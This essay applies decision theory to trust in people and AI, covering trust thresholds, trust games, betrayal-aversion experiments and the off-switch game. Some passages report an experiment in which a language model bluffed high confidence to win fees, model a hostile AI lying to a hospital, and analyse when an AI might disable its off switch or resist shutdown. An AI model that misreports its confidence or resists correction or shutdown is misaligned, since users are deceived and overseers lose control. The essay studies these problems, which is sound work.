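U($1 million) > 0.89 × U($1 million) + 0.10 × U($5 million)

which simplifies to 0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million). But preferring the chance of $5 million in the other pair requires exactly the opposite. No utilities for these sums can explain both choices, however quickly the value of extra money falls off. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, some theorists rescue expected utility by letting the same sum have different utilities in different situations.

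In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people can give extra weight to the worse outcomes as a strategy for getting what they want. For example, the shop owner might start from the worst outcome, −3,000, and multiply the improvement of 4,000 by p² instead of p. She would then trust the system if p² were above 0.90, that is, if p were above about 0.949.

An owner with 4,000 and logarithmic utility, an owner who counts her losses double, and an owner who squares the probability all have thresholds of about 0.95. They would make the same decision about almost any tax system, but if each of them inherited a fortune, only the owner with logarithmic utility would become noticeably more willing to let a machine file her return.

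Robot designers have tried to allow for such attitudes. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), robots that used a later version of prospect theory predicted people's actions under uncertainty more accurately and worked better with them. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, had an agent infer a partner's attitude to risk and adapt to it, though only in simulation. A related experiment with real people, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), paired some participants with a robot that misjudged whether they were cautious or bold. Those teams earned lower rewards and completed fewer tasks than correctly matched ones. Bhat, Shi and colleagues, by contrast, did not find that a better match improved performance.

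### A risk number for each person

Some models represent these differences with a single coefficient. Lalmohammed (2025), in *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents*, defines a person's utility from dealing with an AI agent as

trust × signal strength − λ × perceived risk − cost

Signal strength stands for the reliability of the AI's output, and λ (lambda) for the person's attitude to risk. The cost is the AI's complexity divided by the person's expertise, plus 1 divided by the time she has available.

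Lalmohammed's formula resembles an expected-utility comparison of a probability times a gain against a risk, but it uses signal strength in place of the probability and trust in place of the gain. Signal strength runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the simulation, so it can't be a probability, and no term represents how much a correct answer is worth. If two people use an equally reliable AI, the formula gives twice the benefit to the one who trusts it twice as much. It therefore treats misplaced trust as a benefit to the person who has it. In Coleman's rule, the decision to trust is the result of the calculation and adds nothing to the payoffs.

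The coefficient λ is just as hard to interpret. Lalmohammed calls it risk aversion when defining the formula and loss aversion when setting up the simulation, but these are different things. Its values lie between 0.5 and 1, so if perceived risk means expected loss, a person with a λ of 1 counts losses at face value and everyone else counts them at less than face value, which is the opposite of loss aversion. If perceived risk means something else, λ has no clear meaning without a defined unit of risk. The formula also keeps reliability separate from risk, so a more reliable AI doesn't lower the risk term.

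At the middle of each range in the simulation, trust is 0.75, signal strength is 1 and cost is about 0.85. So the typical person starts out worse off from using the AI, even before the formula subtracts anything for risk. Welfare then rises over time. Lalmohammed concludes that building trust is pivotal to welfare, but the model's assumptions nearly guarantee the rise. Whenever a person approves an AI's output, her trust and the AI's signal strength both increase, and both raise utility.

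Lalmohammed simulated people rather than studying real ones, and drew each person's λ and starting level of trust at random from a chosen range because nobody knows how these are distributed. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) also uses simulated travellers, each with their own personality and levels of trust and autonomy, because its measures of welfare are hard to test on real people. Such simulations can show how differences between people might matter, but a designer who wanted to use a coefficient like λ would have to measure it.

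### Measuring utilities with gambles

The usual way to measure a utility is to offer someone a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. To find the shop owner's utility for 600, a researcher could assign a utility of 0 to her worst outcome, −3,000, and a utility of 1 to her best, 1,000. He would then ask her to choose between a sure 600 and a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability p and otherwise takes 3,000 from her, and adjust p until she has no preference. If that happens when p is 0.95, her utility for 600 is 0.95.

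That number is also her trust threshold for the tax system, since the gamble has the same payoffs as letting the system file, but only if she regards a faulty machine as she would an unlucky draw. People sometimes demand better odds when a risk comes from another's choice than when it comes from chance, and this difference is called the betrayal premium.

Researchers often use a list of choices instead. In a list by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, people choose ten times between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points with each choice. Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. A risk-averse person switches later.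 Depending on the size of the prizes and whether they were real, 56% to 81% of people were risk averse and 6% to 15% sought risk.

Limited wealth can't explain much of this caution when the prizes are a few dollars. Even a person with logarithmic utility and only $10 would switch at the fifth choice, just like someone who cares only about the average payoff. People who switched later must have had another reason, such as loss aversion or a dislike of risk itself. The economist Hans Binswanger tested larger stakes by offering farmers in India lotteries whose prizes sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

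Such methods show that most people are cautious more reliably than they measure how cautious each person is. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that finer measurements are highly inconsistent across individuals, situations and methods of asking. A tax system might estimate one λ from a user's answers about lotteries and another from how she invests her savings, and neither would necessarily predict how she wants her tax return handled.

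### Why utilities don't add up across people

A developer could not compare one user's utility with another's, even with perfect measurements. The researcher gave the shop owner's best outcome a utility of 1, but he could have chosen 100 without changing any prediction about what she would do. If he measured her neighbour in the same way, the neighbour's best outcome would also have a utility of 1, even though the two women might not be equally happy with their best outcomes.

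The choice of scale matters when someone adds up different people's utilities. If a new setting raised one user's utility by 10 and lowered another's by 6, the total would rise by 4. Doubling the second user's scale would make her loss 12, so the total would fall by 2, even though neither person had changed.

Lalmohammed's model adds utilities in this way to get total welfare, then subtracts a penalty for inequality based on the variance of those utilities. The penalty creates a further problem with units, because doubling everyone's utility doubles the sum but quadruples the variance. The choice of scale could therefore change whether a policy looks good or bad.

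Converting everything into money gives a common unit, but using that unit is also a choice. Suppose a company has to decide whether its 95% system should file automatically for two customers, the owner with 100,000 and the owner with 3,500. Filing is worth 196 to the richer owner and −68 to the poorer one, a combined gain of 128. In logarithmic utility, the richer owner gains 0.002 and the poorer one loses 0.017, so the total is negative. Adding up money counts every unit of money equally, while adding up logarithmic utility counts 1% of wealth equally for both owners. Each customer would make the same decision for herself whether she measured the outcome in money or in utility, so their choices can't settle which sum is right, and the company has to make a moral judgement.

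### One level of caution for everyone

A developer who sets a single level of caution makes that judgement for all its users. If the tax system filed only returns that it was at least 96% sure of, none of the four owners would have to take a gamble she didn't want. But the richest owner would lose the equivalent of 196 whenever the system was 95% sure and sent her return back. If the system filed every return it was more than 90% sure of, the richest would lose nothing, but the poorest would bear risks that she would pay to avoid. At exactly 90%, filing would be as bad for the poorest as losing 488.

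Buchak argues that someone who decides for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In her example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts don't work. He would need his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to go without. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, because a client whose financial adviser is too cautious loses the chance of a larger return. In their view, treating a missed gain as less serious than a loss already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion, so the "safe" default depends partly on the developer's own attitude to risk.

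Broadly, an AI agent could be a proxy, which acts as its user would and copies her attitude to risk, or it could be more like an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or restricts. The choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a cautious client discovers that her adviser gambled her pension and won. If she cares about risk only because it affects how much money she ends up with, he has taken nothing from her. If she also cares about not having her savings gambled, he has wronged her even though she is richer. The case for a proxy is stronger if people's attitudes to risk matter to them apart from the outcome.

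Several compromises lie between these two. A developer could copy the user's attitude but rule out reckless settings, start from a default and adjust it, or offer a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a menu of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. Its hypothetical conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. The aggressive one would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A customer can choose between these without knowing anything about her utility function. A tax system could similarly tell its user how often it makes mistakes at each setting and what they tend to cost.

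The developer also takes the risk many times, while each customer takes it once. Most people would refuse a coin toss that won them $1,000 or lost them $750, but many would accept a hundred such tosses, which would lose them money overall only about 7% of the time. A company that files a million returns is like someone who accepts a very large number of tosses. At 95% reliability, it can expect about 50,000 faulty returns, and its average result will hardly vary. A customer has only her own return, so the average gain of 800 doesn't help her if that return is faulty and she has to pay 3,000.

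Instead of guessing how its customers feel about that risk, the company could take it on by promising to pay any penalty. It would need to charge each customer 150 to cover the average cost. A correct return would then be worth 850 and a faulty one −150. For the owner with 100,000, using the system would be worth about 200 more than doing the return herself. For the owner with 3,500, who had been right to refuse the system before, it would be worth about 194 more. Their attitudes to risk would hardly matter, provided the system was right 95% of the time and the penalty was the only harm a mistake could cause.

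## When the trustee has aims of its own

So far, the trustee's chance of success has been a fact about the trustee, like the tax system's 95%. The shop owner could be wrong about the figure, but the system had nothing to gain from doing her return badly. A human bookkeeper decides how carefully to work, and his decision depends on what he gets out of it. If she considers hiring one, the p in Coleman's rule becomes her prediction of his choice, so she has to take his payoffs into account as well as her own.

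### The trust game

Kreps's 1990 trust game is the standard model of this situation, and it includes payoffs for the trustee as well as the trustor. Suppose a bookkeeper who is new in town offers to prepare the shop owner's return. As before, careful work is worth 1,000 to her and careless work −3,000. Doing the return herself is worth 600. The bookkeeper gets nothing if she turns him down. If she hires him, the job is worth 100 to him if he works carefully and 200 if he rushes it.

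```
Shop owner
├── does the return herself ....... she gets 600, he gets 0
└── hires the bookkeeper
    ├── he works carefully ........ she gets 1,000, he gets 100
    └── he rushes the job ......... she gets −3,000, he gets 200
```

Game theorists solve such a game backward from the last move. If the bookkeeper cares only about his own payoff and will never see her again, he prefers 200 to 100 and rushes the job. She can work this out, so her p is 0, below her trust threshold of 0.90, and she does the return herself. She gets 600 and he gets nothing, although both would have preferred careful work, which would have brought her 1,000 and him 100. A promise wouldn't help, because he would have the same reason to break it once she had hired him.

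Her payoffs still set the threshold, but p now depends on his. A fine of 150 for careless work would raise p from 0 to 1 without making him more skilled or nicer. A strong enough conscience would do the same. If she thought 92% of bookkeepers had such a conscience, her p for a stranger would be 0.92, and she should hire him.

### Repetition and reputation

Now suppose the bookkeeper hopes to do her return every year, and she will keep hiring him until he rushes a job and then never again. Let δ (delta) be the value to him today of a payment of 1 next year. It is below 1 because he would rather have the money now and because the shop might close. Working carefully every year is worth

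100 + 100δ + 100δ² + ... = 100/(1 − δ)

while rushing the job brings him 200 once. He works carefully if δ is at least 0.5, so even a completely selfish bookkeeper can be worth hiring if he values the future enough.

The shop owner also has to tell carelessness from bad luck, which is hard if careful bookkeepers sometimes make mistakes. With a δ of 0.9, her future business is worth 900 to the bookkeeper. Rushing gains him 100, so a one in nine chance that she will find out is enough to keep him careful. With a δ of 0.6, her future business is worth only 150, and the chance has to be two in three.

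The arrangement breaks down if the trustee and the person hiring him both know which year will be the last. He has no reason to be careful that year, so she won't hire him for it. He then has nothing to lose by being careless the year before, so she won't hire him then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

A little doubt about what kind of person the bookkeeper is can restore trust. If some bookkeepers are honest whatever the payoffs, a selfish one has a reason to imitate them for a while. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, trace this idea to 1982 work by Kreps and Robert Wilson and, separately, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

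A selfish bookkeeper rushes the job in the last year, so the shop owner hires a bookkeeper that year only if she is at least 90% sure that he is honest. In the year before that, 81% is enough. Suppose selfish bookkeepers work carefully that year a little under half the time. Then the chance of careful work is 81% from the honest ones plus 9% from the selfish ones, or 90%, which just meets her threshold. If he does work carefully, the chance that he is honest rises to 81/90, or 90%, and she can hire him for the final year. Each extra year multiplies the required belief by 0.9. With twenty years ahead, a chance of about 12% that he is honest is enough, provided that he cares enough about future fees and she can see how carefully he worked.

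### How much to tell an AI that may be hostile

Reputation depends on future dealings and on results that the trustor can see. When she has neither, she can still limit how much the trustee can affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study this for a medical decision. A designer, in this case a hospital, decides which facts about its patients to give an AI without knowing whether the AI shares its aims or is trying to harm it.

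The hospital knows from its records how many patients need a certain treatment, but not which ones. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. The hospital gives the AI a further attribute of each patient, such as the timing of an irregular heartbeat, without knowing how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports the relation, and the hospital treats every group in which at least half the patients reportedly need it. A hostile AI can lie, but the numbers it reports have to add up to the total in the hospital's records, or it will be caught.

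Suppose 300 patients in 1,000 need treatment. Without the AI, the hospital should treat nobody, since treating everyone would be worth 300 − 700 = −400. Suppose the AI then reveals an attribute that 300 patients have. The hospital gains 300 in the best case, where these are exactly the patients who need treatment and a friendly AI says so. It loses 300 in the worst case, where none of them needs treatment and a hostile AI claims that they all do. The AI can't get the other 700 treated, because it would have to claim that at least 350 of them need treatment, and the hospital knows from its records that only 300 patients do.

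If the hospital reveals an attribute that only 100 patients have, the most it can gain or lose is 100. Each extra patient whom the AI can single out adds 1 to the best case and takes 1 from the worst. Therefore, if the hospital thinks the AI is more likely to be friendly than hostile, it should reveal an attribute that lets the AI pick out all 300 patients, and otherwise it should reveal nothing. This is Coleman's rule with equal gains and losses, so the threshold is 0.5.

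The choice is less stark when the need for treatment is harder to guess. If 400 patients in 1,000 need treatment and the hospital reveals an attribute that 400 patients have, a hostile AI can tell a better lie, that none of those 400 needs treatment and 400 of the other 600 do. This claim agrees with the records, and the hospital treats those 600 people, though in the worst case none of them needs it.

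The hospital can block this lie by revealing an attribute that slightly fewer than 200 patients have. That leaves more than 800 patients, so 400 cases spread among them make up less than half. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. It limits the gain and the loss to about 200 each.

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Reveal an attribute of 400 patients | Reveal an attribute of just under 200 | Reveal nothing | Best policy |
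|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 120 | 0 | Trust |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.6 | −200 | −40 | 0 | Distrust |

The hospital should switch from trusting to hedging when the chance that the AI is hostile reaches one in three, and from hedging to revealing nothing when it reaches one in two. Compared with hedging, full trust gains an extra 200 if the AI is friendly and loses an extra 400 if it is hostile, so the hospital has to be at least two-thirds sure that the AI is friendly before trusting it fully.

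The chance of hostility at which hedging becomes worthwhile differs between groups of patients. It is 12.5% in a group where 65% need treatment, but about 48% in a group where 52% need it. The threshold is higher in the second group because hedging there lets the AI influence only 4% of the patients, which gives up nearly all of the AI's help.

These thresholds assume that revealing the attribute lets a friendly AI do as much good as possible and a hostile one as much harm as possible. The attribute might be much less useful to a friendly AI. If only 225 of the 300 patients with the first attribute needed treatment, treating them all would gain 225 − 75 = 150 instead of 300. With the possible loss still at 300, the hospital should reveal the attribute only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the AI is friendly.

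The hospital may also know something about how much an attribute could reveal. In an extension of the model, it can choose attributes that might prove that a patient needs treatment but could never prove that he doesn't. With 300 patients in need and an even chance of hostility, the best choice singles out about 163 patients, and at least 16% of any group it creates must need treatment. A friendly AI can then gain the hospital 163, while a hostile one can lose it only about 110. No policy had a positive expected value at even odds in the simpler model. With the extension, full disclosure is best up to a 35% chance of hostility, and withholding everything is best only above about 71%.

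The AI in this model is either entirely friendly or entirely hostile, and the hospital consults it once. Fudenberg and Liang leave the cases of partly shared aims and repeated advice to future work.

### An AI that earns a fee when people use it

An AI can also have a milder conflict of interest, in which it does not aim to harm the user but earns money each time she gives it a task. Arghal and colleagues model an agent of this kind that states its confidence before each task. The user then either delegates the task or does it herself, which always succeeds but takes more effort.

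Suppose a software engineer is working through a list of features. A working feature is worth 100 to her, writing it herself takes effort worth 40, and the agent charges 10 whether or not it succeeds. Writing the feature herself leaves her with 60. Delegating it leaves her with 90 if the agent succeeds and −10 if it fails, so her threshold is 70/100, or 0.70.

The agent privately knows whether a task is easy for it, with a 90% chance of success, or hard, with a 30% chance. It can report high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees over time. The engineer doesn't know which kind she has. If she knew that her agent was honest, she would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

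In the full model she is also unsure how able the agent is, but the main mechanism works even when she knows this. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy for the agent, she thinks there is a 50% chance it is honest, and strategic agents always report high confidence. High reports then come from all the easy tasks, which are 60% of the total, and from the hard tasks of strategic agents, which are another 20%. The chance of success after a high report is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3)/0.8, or 75%. This is above her threshold, so she delegates even though she knows the agent may be bluffing. She would stop delegating only if she thought the chance it was honest was below 25%.

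What she sees next changes that chance:

| What she sees | Chance that the agent is honest |
|---|---|
| Before the task | 50% |
| High confidence, then success | 45% |
| High confidence, then failure | 15% |
| Low confidence | 100% |

If the agent claims high confidence and then fails, the failure is strong evidence against its honesty, because failures are much more common on hard tasks and an honest agent wouldn't have claimed high confidence on a hard task. If the trustor also doubted the agent's ability, a report of low confidence would make her think it more honest but less able.

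Suppose there are two tasks and the first is hard. If a strategic agent reports low confidence, it gives up the first fee but is sure to get the second. If it bluffs, it gets the first fee but has a 70% chance of failing and losing the second. It bluffs whenever the first fee is worth more to it than 70% of the second.

A more patient agent still bluffs sometimes, on 43% of hard tasks in this example. At that rate, one failure lowers her belief that it is honest to exactly 25%, which leaves her undecided about delegating again. More initial trust makes the problem worse, because if she starts out more than about 65% sure that the agent is honest, she will still delegate after one failure, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task.

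Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is never an equilibrium of the two-task game, meaning that it cannot last once each side responds as well as it can to the other. If the user believed every report, she would blame every failure on bad luck. A strategic agent would then start bluffing, because a bluff would do it no harm. An agent can also report too little confidence. If it expects to fail, it can hide this by getting itself turned down, but this can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks that most agents are strategic.

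They then put a language model in the agent's role, told it the true chance of success, and varied the user's beliefs and the importance of future fees. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed about 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts constant bluffing. It may have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. On average, it said there was a 68% chance that she would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to do so.

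On real multiple-choice questions in mathematics, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. The incentives of the game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. They also made its stated confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Outside the game, the model's confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but in the game the difference was only 13.9 points.

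Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the measured bluffing, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because she could discount high reports but couldn't tell which ones were bluffs. The users in these calculations follow a formula, so the percentages don't predict what real users would lose.

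Still, the practical conclusion is plausible for any agent with such incentives. Developers can't make its confidence reports trustworthy just by improving its knowledge of its own abilities, since the agent in the first experiment already had the right numbers. Changing what it earns would help more. If the engineer's agent had to pay 20 for each failure, it would lose an average of 4 on a hard task and earn an average of 8 on an easy one. It would then do best to report both truthfully, even with no reputation to protect. The user in the model cannot impose such a charge, but a large customer might be able to write one into a contract.

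### When the machine is the trustor

A machine may have to decide whether to trust a person's judgment, for instance when she wants to switch it off. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop her, because it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would do better to leave its off switch alone.

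In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can go ahead without asking, which stands for disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to a person by proposing the action and letting her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but only she knows U, the action's utility to her.

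Suppose she always decides correctly. If U is positive she allows the action, and the result is worth U. If U is negative she switches the robot off, and the result is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth the larger of U and 0 in every case, and its expected utility is

E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either, so deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both, even if the robot is nearly certain that the action is good.

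Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

People make mistakes, though. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to a person who decides wrongly with some probability. If she errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth

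0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

For an error rate of e, it is worth 6 − 14e, which falls to 0 when e is 6/14, or about 43%. At higher error rates, the robot should switch itself off.

Coleman's rule also applies with the roles reversed, when the robot decides whether to trust the person. Its alternative is to switch off. Compared with switching off, trusting her gains the robot 6 on average if she judges correctly and loses it 8 on average if she judges wrongly. The robot should therefore trust her if the probability that she judges correctly is above 8/14, or about 57%.

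The value of deferring also depends on which kind of mistake the person makes. Deferring to someone who approves everything is worth −2 to the robot, the same as acting alone, while deferring to someone who stops every harmful action and half of the good ones is worth 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. On one version of their formula, the person would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the harmful one only 12% of the time. Deferring to her would be worth about 3.4, more than deferring to someone who made as many mistakes overall but was equally likely to make either kind.

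The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more reliable a person must be for deferring to her to be worthwhile. If U is +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, acting alone is worth 8.5. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 9.5, only 1 more, and deferring stops being worthwhile if she errs more than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer him an off switch.

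A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, and it should defer only if she never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person of limited rationality, in which the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted deferred more readily but were less useful to the people they served.

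### Objections to the off-switch result

The robot might misunderstand the person's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob that is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Asking first raises this to 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice would stop the booking in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it.

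Asking helps so little that Rob should stop if it has more than about a 1.2% chance of mishearing "yes" as "no" or the reverse. It should also stop if the question bothers Alice by more than 0.5. The original game leaves out these problems. Better microphones and quicker questions would help, but an assistant that is nearly always right will always gain little from asking.

Neth also argues that a machine might not value information. Deferring is useful to a machine because it lets the decision depend on what the person knows. But the usual proof that free information never hurts assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Under some theories of rational choice, including Buchak's, it is sometimes rational to avoid evidence that might mislead. And no real machine has enough computing power to revise its beliefs perfectly. One could reply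 that designers should build machines that maximise expected utility, but Neth answers that many people are cautious about risk and may want machines that share their caution.

This objection has little force if the person is a perfect judge, because deferring to her is then at least as good as acting, whatever the value of U. Even a machine that cares mainly about the worst outcome has no reason to avoid deferring in that case. The objection matters once her answers can mislead the machine.

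Another assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

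| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth 2, so always asking is worth 1 overall. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by running older code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asking only about newer code, which is worth 2.5. So even with a perfectly rational user and an AI whose only aim is what is best for her, both do better if the AI sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

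If the AI can tell the user everything it knows, it can always defer to her without any loss. But Garber and colleagues show that letting the AI send only a short message, or giving the user somewhat more information, can lead it to defer less often. Someone who wants the AI to defer every time may have to accept a lower expected utility.

The most disputed objection concerns what the machine could learn without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn U, and then decide for itself. Suppose it could discover whether U is +10 or −20 by studying the person's past behaviour, at a loss of 1 unit of utility. Its expected utility would be 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is less than the 6 from deferring to a perfect judge but more than the 3.2 from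 deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time. A machine that expected to learn a great deal about people in this way would have less and less reason to let them overrule it.

One reply is that this would be harmless, because a machine that had learned what people want would stop them from switching it off only when switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards. The post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible" (a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down). *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others that a machine can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal orders.

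The reply works only if the possibilities the machine considers include what people actually want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that sets out to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, though it isn't quite sure which colour that is. It might let people correct it about the colour, but if it had no doubt about the paperclips, it would treat an attempt to switch it off as an error of judgment. Its designers would want the off switch most in that case, and the machine's uncertainty about the colour would give it no reason to let them use it.

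## Whether people decide as the model predicts

The expected-utility model predicts that if two gambles offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, a person who cares only about those payoffs should take both or neither. It shouldn't matter to her whether a stranger, a machine or a coin decides the outcome. This is easy to test, and economists and psychologists have mostly done so by comparing whether people choose to trust someone and whether they accept a lottery with the same payoffs.

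### The price of betrayal

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered students a choice between a sure $10 and a risk that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should take the risk if the chance of the good outcome is above

(10 − 8)/(15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 0.29

The 145 participants, including partners, each took part in one of three versions. In the first, 25 people faced a lottery that affected nobody else. In the trust game, 31 people each chose between a sure $10 for both themselves and a partner, and letting the partner decide the outcome. The partner could then take $15 and leave the trustor $15, or take $22 and leave the trustor $8. In the third version, 29 people had partners with the same payoffs, but chance decided the outcome. This version shows whether people mind how much a partner gets when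 nobody has betrayed them.

Participants didn't know the odds. Each named a *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would take the gamble. If the true probability, which didn't depend on her answer, was at least that high, she got the gamble. Otherwise she got $10. She had no reason to exaggerate, because if she would accept a 40% chance but asked for 60%, she would get the $10 when the true chance was 50%, even though she preferred the gamble. Her answer was therefore in effect her trust threshold.

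| Who decides the outcome | Does a partner's payoff depend on it? | Mean minimum probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Chance | Yes | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The partner | Yes | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Before they would trust, people required a chance of an equal split that was 22 percentage points higher when the partner decided than when a random draw decided and the partner's payoffs were the same. This difference is called the *betrayal premium*. Only 29% of partners were willing to share equally, so the average trustor required a much higher chance than she actually had.

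Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that a betrayed trustor suffers a further loss on top of the money. We can roughly estimate its size from the average minimums if we treat dollars as utilities. The minimum of 0.32 implies that a bad outcome from chance felt like ending up with $7.65, while the minimum of 0.54 implies that the same outcome from a partner felt like $4.13. The betrayal would then be as bad as losing another $3.50, which is more than the $2 the trustor actually lost.

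The premium can't be 22 points in every case, because someone who already needs a 90% chance would then need 112%. Treating betrayal as an extra loss avoids this problem. If being cheated by a bookkeeper felt to the shop owner like losing another 2,000, her loss would rise from 3,600 to 5,600, and her threshold from 90% to 93%.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their method shows how people judged the whole gamble but not which part they disliked. The trustors might have minded giving up control, or owing their money to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who took a good wage and then shirked. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, an article in *Experimental Economics*, suggests loss aversion as another possible cause.

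Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same reluctance to risk betrayal in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. This reluctance may benefit groups. In experiments by Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, groups that included people who disliked betrayal had more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them.

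### Trusting against the odds

Other experiments have found the opposite, that people take risks on a stranger that they would refuse in a lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, gave students at Cornell University $5 each. Each student could keep the money or give it to an anonymous partner, in which case it grew to $20. The partner could then return $10 or keep everything. Each student also decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn, which would pay $10 if the ball was white.

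The researchers had already collected decisions from 77 partners, so they could sort the partners into groups and tell each trustor her true chance of getting money back. That chance was 80% for 40 trustors and 46% for 35, and the urn had the same odds.

| Chance of getting $10 | Bet on the urn | Trusted the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |

With a 46% chance of success, risking the $5 returns $4.60 on average, so someone who cares only about her own money should keep it unless she enjoys risk. Most students did keep it when the outcome depended on a draw from an urn, but most gave it away when it depended on another person. The better odds raised the share who bet by 49 percentage points, but the share who trusted by only 16. The study was too small to show whether the odds affect trust at all, since the 16-point rise could be due to chance, but it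 does show that they affected trust less than betting.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both sets of results can be right. The participants in the earlier study named the conditions on which they would trust, which is a bit like deciding whether to enter a game. The Cornell students already had a partner and had to say yes or no to him. In another experiment by the same researchers, over 60% of people trusted a partner who had already been assigned to them, but only about 35% handed over their money when the partner would be assigned after they decided. On this view, people dislike being betrayed, but not as much as they dislike showing a particular person that they don't trust him.

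The payoffs also differed: if the trustor refused, the partner got nothing in the Cornell game but $10 in the earlier one. Trustors at Cornell may therefore have felt selfish about refusing. Fetchenhauer and Dunning doubt that this explains much. They cite an experiment by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels in which people could either take a sure sum or gamble for themselves and someone else. People gambled about equally often whether taking the sure sum left the other person with nothing (46%) or with the same amount as themselves (48%).

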